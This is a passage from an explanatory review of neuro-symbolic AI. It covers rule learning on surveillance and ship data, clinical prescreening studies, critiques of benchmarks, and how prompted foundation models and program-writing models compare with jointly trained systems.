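The problem in *XLOG*'s experiments is harder because the system also has to learn the rules. One experiment uses CAVIAR, a collection of surveillance videos, and the task is to detect when two people are meeting. The inputs are the people's coordinates and their activity, such as "active" or "inactive", so other software or people have already done most of the perception. XLOG learned the rule that two people are meeting if they are close together and either both active or both inactive.

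In one version, a small network learned the meaning of "close" from the meeting labels alone. It did about as well as a hand-set distance threshold, with an average F1 score of 0.83 against the threshold's 0.79. But when the system had to learn when a meeting starts and ends, it scored 0.73 with the hand-set threshold and 0.001 with the learned network. The network had learned something sensible about distance, but the rule search rejected the network in nine of ten runs because it accounted for too few additional meeting starts.

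The data was also flawed, because some scenes appeared in both the training and test sets. After the XLOG team separated them, the F1 score for meetings fell to zero. One group of related scenes contains 1,323 of the 1,812 frames that show a meeting. The system's rule for those frames was clearly stated, but it detected no meetings in any other scene.

A second experiment uses ship tracks off Brest, with 3,548 recorded meetings at sea. XLOG's F1 score was 0.67 when it selected rules and 0.74 when it weighted them. Adding one more relation, for ships that stay close and slow for at least four minutes, raised the score to 0.997. The labels came from a hand-written rule applied to the same tracks, so the score measures how well XLOG recovers a known rule, not how well it detects real meetings. Neither experiment compares XLOG with a purely neural system, so we can't tell from them whether the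 rules beat learning from data alone.

### Hospitals and factories

Hospitals are testing neuro-symbolic language models for prescreening, in which staff read patients' records to find people who may qualify for a clinical trial. A randomized trial compared staff working alone with staff assisted by such a model, using the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. A second study covers prescreening for a large prostate cancer trial. *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026), on the American Society of Clinical Oncology's news site, ASCO AI in Oncology, reports that the model improved the workflow and the diversity of eligible patients, but gives no figures. DecenTrialz's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction* appears to describe the same study, which it says used past results for comparison instead of a control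 group.

Both studies compare staff with AI to staff without it. This is the right comparison for a hospital, but even a clear success would not show that the symbolic part helped, because a purely neural language model might do as well. There is also a commercial interest. The company Mendel AI sponsors the prostate study, and ASCO's *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening* lists Ravi Parikh, an investigator in the randomized trial, as having an ownership interest in the company.

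Some projects have no results yet. In *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026), Penn State announced a system that combines neural networks with a graph of engineering rules. The team plans to test it on weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and on assembly lines at General Motors. If the network detects tiny holes in a weld, for example, the system could follow the graph to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a change for the welder to check.

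This project's purpose is explanation, the least tested of the four promised benefits. The driving and game studies measured accuracy, compliance or scores, not whether explanations helped anyone find a mistake. Marra and colleagues add that an explanation from the rules faithfully describes the reasoning step but does not show how the network arrived at its concepts.

### Reviewing the published record

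Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, searched leading language and vision conferences from 2017 to 2024 and examined 172 papers. Where they could compare neuro-symbolic systems with purely neural ones on real data, the results were mixed:

- For finding relations between people, places and organizations across a whole document, a system called JMLR, which learns its own rules, clearly beat a neural rival on one benchmark and matched it on others.
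- For checking claims against evidence, QA-NatVer, which constructs a proof for each verdict, was notably less accurate than a neural system. The reviewers blame its small training set. The neural system needed no labelled data at all, which is the reverse of the usual promise.
- For detecting fake news, a system that combines text and images was a few points less accurate than its neural rival, probably because the rival used better vision models.

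The fake-news system classifies an item as fake if the image is manipulated, conflicts with the text, or comes from another context. This rule has the same form as the `stop` rule, so it allows the same reasoning shortcuts.

Delvecchio and colleagues also found that researchers often test a new method on synthetic or toy tasks designed around its strengths. Delvecchio's group considers such tasks unsuitable for drawing conclusions. The group also found substantial inconsistencies between papers that used the same neural baselines, even on WN18RR, a standard test of predicting missing links in a database.

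### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Other researchers make similar complaints. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes the existing benchmarks as having simple inputs and few concepts, and adds harder tasks that use images of playing cards. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, point out that each digit in MNIST addition depends only on its own image, so the task amounts to several separate classification problems. They also consider the ROAD-R rules very simple, because most just forbid two labels from occurring together.

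MNIST addition also doesn't involve the work of writing rules. The more realistic studies only partly fix this, because people wrote the rules for the driving videos and the games, and XLOG built its own rules from relations that people chose.

The choice of rule can also favour one system in a comparison. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compared neural and neuro-symbolic systems trained on different amounts of data. The neuro-symbolic system had its largest advantage in accuracy when adding three handwritten digits with 5% of the training data. In this task, the supplied rule does the part that is hard for a network to learn.

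Buleshnyi and colleagues respond to the criticism with a different kind of artificial task. In real data, image difficulty, the number of labels and rule complexity vary together, so it is hard to tell which caused a result. Their generator, NeSySy, controls each separately. It draws a random logical formula and uses a neural network to assign outputs to random inputs. A solver then discards or repairs any output that breaks the formula, so the rules always hold in the data.

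One setting is the number of conditions per output variable. With few conditions, the formula hardly restricts the outputs, while with many, so few outputs are valid that a network can easily learn them. The task was hardest for a plain network at about two conditions per variable. The table shows, in percent, how much three methods improved on the plain network's accuracy at that ratio.

| Training examples | Built-in rule layer (CCN+) | Solver finds nearest valid output | Network predicts outputs in sequence |
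|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The rules helped less as the amount of data grew, as on the driving videos. The best method was the network in the last column, which was not given the rules. It bases each prediction on the previous outputs, so it can learn from the examples which combinations occur. In a related test, 1.1% of its predictions broke the formula, versus 10.5% for the plain network. Comparing against a weaker network that predicts each output independently can therefore overstate the value of the rules.

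The solver's good result calls for some caution, because the generator can use the same kind of repair to create the data. On the driving videos, which came from real scenes, changing as few labels as possible lowered accuracy.

NeSySy also tested DeepProbLog on tasks where the label indicates only whether the hidden concepts satisfy the formula. DeepProbLog beat a neural network of the same design when the formula was moderately restrictive, and when both used small networks. With larger networks, the two were about equally accurate. The network that predicts in sequence still cannot guarantee that its outputs satisfy the formula, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to it as the next step.

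## Do large pretrained models make joint training unnecessary?

Nearly every system described so far learns its concepts from labels, rules or both. A foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data, can often name the concepts in a photograph or a text without any training on the task. A programmer can then pass these names to a program that applies the rules and skip joint training.

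Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) call this design neuro-symbolic prompting in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. To add five handwritten digits, their system sends each image to the model with a short instruction and five solved examples, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 9. A Python program then adds the five replies. This is the same hard hand-over as before, but it relies on broad pretraining instead of concept labels. Because no part of the system has to learn from the sum, the program needs no gradient or weighted model count.

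### Trained against prompted systems

Stein and colleagues compared this design on five tasks with two systems that learn from final answers. Scallop trains on the most likely explanations of each label, and ISED estimates its gradients by sampling. The table gives the accuracy of the best system of each type, with the differences rounded down.

| Task | Question | Best trained | Best prompted | Training ahead by |
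|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | What do five handwritten digits add up to? | 0.975 | 0.860 | 0.11 |
| HWF5 | What is the value of a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators? | 0.966 | 0.710 | 0.25 |
| Leaf | Which plant does this leaf come from? | 0.823 | 0.509 | 0.31 |
| CLUTRR | How are two people in a short story related? | 0.400 | 0.790 | −0.39 |
| CLEVR | Questions about a scene of simple objects | 0.750 | 0.900 | −0.15 |

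The gap on Sum5 is smaller when measured per digit. A system that adds five digits correctly 86% of the time reads about 97% of single digits correctly, compared with about 99.5% for Scallop. InternVL2.5, an open model with 78 billion parameters, scored 0.83 on Sum5 but zero on the formulas, which suggests a systematic fault rather than ordinary misreading. Training can also fail, as with ISED, which scored only 0.023 on the formulas.

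Larger models usually did better. On Sum5, the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.075, 0.595 and 0.790. Stein and colleagues conclude that training a specialized perception network brings diminishing returns as foundation models grow. But the strongest models they tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, are several generations behind those of late 2026. The gaps on digits and formulas are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the gap on leaves has a different cause.

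### Right answers from wrong concepts

Part of the trained systems' lead came from fitting the quirks of their data. Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them hard for a person to see. The trained system lost 0.21 in accuracy on the formulas and 0.11 on the leaves, while the prompted one lost 0.06 on each. On Sum5, noise pushed the trained system below the prompted one. By these figures, the trained system would still lead on the leaves and on the formulas, where the accuracies would be about 0.76 and 0.65. Training had made perception more sensitive to noise, but this does not account for the whole lead.

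The team then examined the problems that Scallop solved and a prompted Gemini model missed. Scallop's concepts were right in none of these cases on CLUTRR, 14% on CLEVR and 16% on Leaf, which suggests that more accurate perception does not explain most of these wins. In one CLUTRR story, Scallop reached the correct relationship from the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son. In one CLEVR scene, it classified a large sphere as small but still answered correctly because the program did not use that sphere. These percentages cover only problems that Gemini missed, so they do not measure how often Scallop's concepts are wrong overall.

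The leaf task uses a decision tree over the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The dataset has no labels for these, so Stein and colleagues hired ten people to judge 15 photographs for each feature. Scallop and Gemini had disagreed on every photograph, and Scallop had identified the right species each time. The table shows how often the raters rejected Scallop's answer and how well they agreed with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

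| Feature | Raters rejected Scallop's answer | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8% | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

The raters favoured Gemini only modestly on edge and shape, and they hardly agreed on texture. These ratings cast as much doubt on the rule's vocabulary as on Scallop, because a decision tree cannot work reliably with features that people cannot see in the photograph.

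Stein and colleagues call the effect "symbol hallucination". It includes reasoning shortcuts and cases where an imperfect program reaches the right answer only from a wrong concept. One photograph shows a folded leaf that looks oblong, although its species has elliptical leaves. Gemini answered "oblong", a fair description of the photograph, and the decision tree returned the wrong plant. Joint training hides this kind of flaw in a rule by distorting the concepts so that the rule gives the right answer, while prompting leaves the flaw visible.

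### The same rule on unfamiliar images

Chen and colleagues tested how well prompting works when the images change but the rule does not. Their system, VLC, combines a prompted vision-language model with a compiled circuit, as described earlier. They used three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, computing the XOR of a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and checking whether all shapes of the same kind have the same colour. The table gives accuracy in percent on small images (three digits per number or row, or three shapes) and on large ones (seven). Every system used the 7-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

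| System | Addition, 3 | Addition, 7 | XOR, 3 | XOR, 7 | Shapes, 3 | Shapes, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, prompted | 27.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Model alone, trained on answers for small images | 79.7 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| Prism: a language model reasons over the concepts | 50.2 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| VLC | 54.6 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
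| VLC, model trained on concepts in small images | 86.5 | 53.1 | 99.8 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 |

Training on answers made the model nearly perfect on small XOR and shape images, but it did no better than chance at XOR on seven digits. Since the circuit is exact, VLC's errors all come from perception. If VLC read 99% of single digits correctly, it would get about 94% of the small additions right instead of 54.6%. The task was easier for digit readers in earlier experiments, though, because each digit was a separate image.

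Which method is more accurate depends on the model and on how the images change. With InternVL3.5 as the vision-language model, VLC scored 78.7% on seven-digit addition and 87.4% on seven-digit XOR. InternVL3.5 trained on answers again collapsed on both, but it kept 97.7% on seven shapes, almost level with VLC. Chen and colleagues also changed the look of small images. When they turned the digits red, the Qwen model trained on answers still got 78.8% of the sums right, well above the 56.2% of VLC without concept training. With colours it had not seen in training, the Qwen model's accuracy on the shape task fell from 100% to 79.8%, while VLC's fell from 96.0% to 91.5%.

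The pretrained model was more limited on a driving task with computer-generated scenes. The traffic rules refer to 21 concepts per image, and the model did not get all 21 right in any test image. After training on concept labels for 6,820 images, it got them all right in 37.3% of test images. This gave VLC the highest accuracy of the systems compared, but the improvement came from labels, which prompting was supposed to make unnecessary.

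Replacing the circuit with a short Python program for XOR gave almost the same accuracy. The symbolic step also took little time. On the small addition test, VLC took 202 seconds and the prompted model alone took 208.

### What the models of late 2026 can see

Current models perceive far more than the ones in these two studies. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models with specialist vision systems and with people. GPT-6 Astra beat the specialists by 10.7 points in detecting objects and by 4.3 points in tracing their outlines. It also matched people in reasoning about two-dimensional layouts, scoring 96.0 against their 95.8. It came close to the specialist system in three-dimensional object detection, but scored only 17.3. A team that wants bounding boxes around ordinary objects now has little reason to train a detector from scratch.

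Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) found in *What Makes a Gavagai?* that novel concepts are harder. They show a model one picture of an invented kind of creature and a few of creatures that are not of this kind. The model must then pick out more of the same kind. Suppose the positive example has a cat's shape, a wooden texture and stripes. One negative example is wooden and another is striped, so the shape must define the kind. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.886 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.904 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The best open model, the largest version of Gemma 4, scored 0.671.

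Both commercial models did best when shape defined the kind (0.94 and 0.96) and worst when a surface pattern did (0.81 and 0.82). These scores come from a version of the test that told the models which three properties to consider and that only one mattered. Even the frontier models did substantially better with this hint, so part of their difficulty was working out which properties to consider. Several models also failed when Ogata and colleagues gave them the correct properties of every picture, especially when the models had to combine several negative examples. A program could do that step exactly by crossing out each property of the positive example that appears in a negative one.

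### Does perception or reasoning limit these models?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, measured the two limits separately with a method called PARA. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and ran two tests with a stronger model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna. In the perception test, the stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model answered again using that description. In the reasoning test, the original model wrote the description, and the stronger model answered from it. The table shows the share of failures fixed in each test, averaged over 17 benchmarks.

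| Model | Better description | Stronger reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 43% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 33% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 48% | 36% |

Many failures could be fixed by either a better description or a stronger reasoner, so they are counted under both. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, better descriptions fixed 41% of the smallest model's failures, stronger reasoning fixed 64%, and the two together fixed about 73%. On MathVista, better descriptions helped all four models more than stronger reasoning did, even though the benchmark tests mathematics with pictures, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what limits a model.

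Perception scores slightly higher than reasoning for every model, but the method favours perception. A success counted whether the model answered from the description alone or from the description and the image, so perception had more chances than reasoning. Yang and colleagues also used only 200 questions per benchmark, and none of the four models is a frontier system.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, examined the internals of four small open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They asked about one visual fact at a time: the colour of a marked object, which side has more dots, where one object lies relative to another, or the full shape of a partly hidden object. Answering without written reasoning, the models averaged 87 to 91% accuracy, where guessing would give 31%. Judging which side of the picture has more red circles, with some shapes partly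 hidden, requires several of these facts together. Accuracy on that question was 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models use the facts they encode. They took two nearly identical pictures with different answers and copied the network's internal values for the first picture into its processing of the second. In the early and middle layers, this shifted the scores toward the first picture's answer more often than copying values from a control picture did.

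Written reasoning raised accuracy on the combined question to 75.5%, and the share of picture pairs in which the model got both pictures right rose from 21.0% to 61.8%. One of the four models did slightly worse overall, and it reached its output limit in 42% of attempts. The combined question is structured like a small neuro-symbolic task, with colours, shapes and positions as concepts and counting as the rule. Small errors adding up may explain some of the low score without reasoning, but reasoning could not have raised the score so much if the models had not extracted most of the facts from the pictures.

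A third diagnosis places the difficulty between perception and reasoning. Tong, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *MM-OPD*, replaced each image with a caption or with the code that draws it, and the same models' accuracy rose by 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points. In some failures, the model had written down the correct values from a chart and then reasoned from other, misleading ones. While it produced its final answer, the model's attention weights were also higher on misleading facts when the input was an image and on correct facts when it was text.

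However, the captions and code came with the datasets, so they also corrected anything the model would have misread. Yang and colleagues found that their four models scored 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when answering from their own descriptions of the image than from the image itself. The benchmarks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain in *MM-OPD* came from more accurate facts, not just from putting them in symbolic form.

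### An explicit reasoner for reliability

Stein and colleagues favor keeping the program even when the network is very capable. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, they compared a program run on the model's concepts with the model's step-by-step reasoning. On CLUTRR, the program's accuracy stayed high as the stories required more steps, while the model's fell behind. On CLEVR, the program was also more accurate and more stable on complex questions. When an answer is wrong, a person can find the concept that caused the error. In one CLEVR example, the system had listed a metal cylinder as rubber.

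VLC's results on larger images support the same view, but both studies used weak reasoners by today's standards. Prism's language model had only 7 billion parameters, and its prompt required the value without any explanation, so it could not work through the digits one at a time. A current model that reasons in writing should handle the XOR of seven digits easily. Even compared with better models, a symbolic circuit still has the advantage of guaranteed correctness. An addition circuit gives the right sum for every pair of numbers it receives, and a team can check it once and reuse it, whereas a 99% test score does not show which inputs will fail.

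### Symbols inside the network

Another possibility is to let the network do all the reasoning. All six models in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* matched or exceeded people on mathematical questions with pictures, scoring 78.8 to 92.5 against 78.7 for people. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that networks can manage tasks that seem to need symbols because their internal lists of numbers already have a symbolic structure.

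The structure is one that Paul Smolensky, a member of the team, proposed in 1990. It pairs each element (a filler) with its position (a role), multiplies the two and adds up the products. As a tiny example, let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let "first" be (1, 0) and "second" be (0, 1). Then

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1),

while AC is (1, 3). Adding the letters without their roles would give 4 in both cases and lose the order. In a real network, each filler and role is a long list of numbers, and a further transformation scrambles the result, so nobody can read the structure off directly.

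To look for it, McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this type to the values that a language model computes for its input. They then replaced the model's values with the formula's and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They tested GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The average drop in accuracy was never more than 2.4 points.

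They could also edit one part of the structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, the model outputs −14. After the team subtracted the product for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", the model output −34, the correct answer for −2 + 8 × −4. Across 31 kinds of edit, including moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, the model produced the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

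This is good evidence that a network can keep track of which symbol plays which part, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a reasoner. The formula describes how the model stores its input, not how it derives an answer, and GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right. The researchers supplied the list of roles for each task themselves, and the analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 GPU-hours. All the tasks used text, so the experiments don't show whether an image of a red light leads to an equally tidy internal symbol. A developer can also add a new traffic rule to a program and be sure the program will apply it, but can't be sure that such a network will.

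### Models that write their own programs

A network can also determine when to compute. ViperGPT, a 2023 system that Chen and colleagues tested, uses a language model to write a program that calls vision models. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks, and the system got 84.7% of the seven-shape images right. On addition it scored 19.7% with three digits and almost zero with seven, because the separate object detector could not find the digits. With CodeLlama, a weaker language model, the programs for addition and shapes were wrong.

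*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) separates the description of a problem from the method of solving it. For a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model first lists the positions of the walls, boxes, goals and player. It can crop the image, measure colours or outline regions to check a detail. Then it writes a program that searches for a solution using the list, without access to the image. If the result looks wrong, the model can correct a misread wall in the list or a faulty move in the program without changing the other. Nobody gives the model the format of the list or the rules of the program in advance.

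The table compares the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoning in text with the same model using Vis2State, in percent.

| Benchmark | Text reasoning only | Vis2State | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (mazes, box pushing and similar puzzles) | 82.3 | 97.8 | – |
| PuzzleVQA (abstract patterns) | 85.2 | 93.3 | – |
| VisualPuzzles (mixed reasoning) | 61.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| VisuLogic (visual logic) | 35.5 | 49.1 | 51.4 |

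Accuracy rose from 41% to 100% on mazes and from 57% to 100% on box pushing. Both puzzles have exact rules and require a kind of search that computers do well. On VisuLogic's spatial questions, accuracy rose only from 37.7% to 39.8%, perhaps because it is hard to write down what matters in a picture of a folded or rotated shape. The text-only version lacked both the inspection tools and the program, so these gains reflect both better perception and better search.

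General coding agents do well with the same approach. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI solved 100 visual reasoning tasks by writing code, with average scores of 0.923, 0.894 and 0.893 out of 1. Programs generated the tasks, so the pictures, unlike street scenes, are probably clean enough for code to measure precisely.

Here the model writes the rules as well as the concepts, which brings the risks of having a language model write rules. If it describes the maze incorrectly, a correct search can return a wrong route with no sign of error. However, a person can check both the list and the program, unlike the internal values of GPT-OSS.

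### What prompting leaves unsolved

Prompting also brings back the weakness of the hard hand-over. VLC's circuit adds the numbers it receives without any information about how uncertain each digit was.

A right answer also doesn't show that the concepts are right. On rows of seven digits, VLC's model read every digit correctly in 48.8% of the images, yet the XOR was right in 60.3%, because two misread digits can cancel out. On the seven-shape images, the model got all the shapes and colours right 62.4% of the time and the answer right 92.2%. Unlike joint training, prompting doesn't reward a model for learning these misreadings, but a developer who checks only the answers would still miss them.

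The greatest loss from skipping joint training is the training signal. When VLC gives a wrong sum, the model isn't updated. In DeepProbLog, the addition rule turns the same error into a target for each digit. Reinforcement learning, now a standard way to train vision-language models, rewards correct final answers but has no rule for separating errors in reading the picture from errors in inference. Yang and colleagues found that such training improved models less on benchmarks where more of their failures came from perception. They added a term that steers the model's visual attention in its worse answers toward that in its best answer to the same question. This raised a small Qwen model's average score on seven benchmarks from 46.5 to 49.4.

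Developers can fine-tune a foundation model on the task, which Stein and colleagues consider better than prompting in many cases. They recommend it for specialised fields that the pretraining data barely covers, and they also see a place for small networks where computing power is limited. DeepProbLog's tiny digit reader learned from sums alone, while VLC's 7-billion-parameter model needed concept labels to read three-digit numbers well. If developers fine-tune the model through the rules, with final answers as the labels, reasoning shortcuts become possible again. A model that already recognises pedestrians may be less likely to confuse them with red lights, but the loss still doesn't penalise that confusion.
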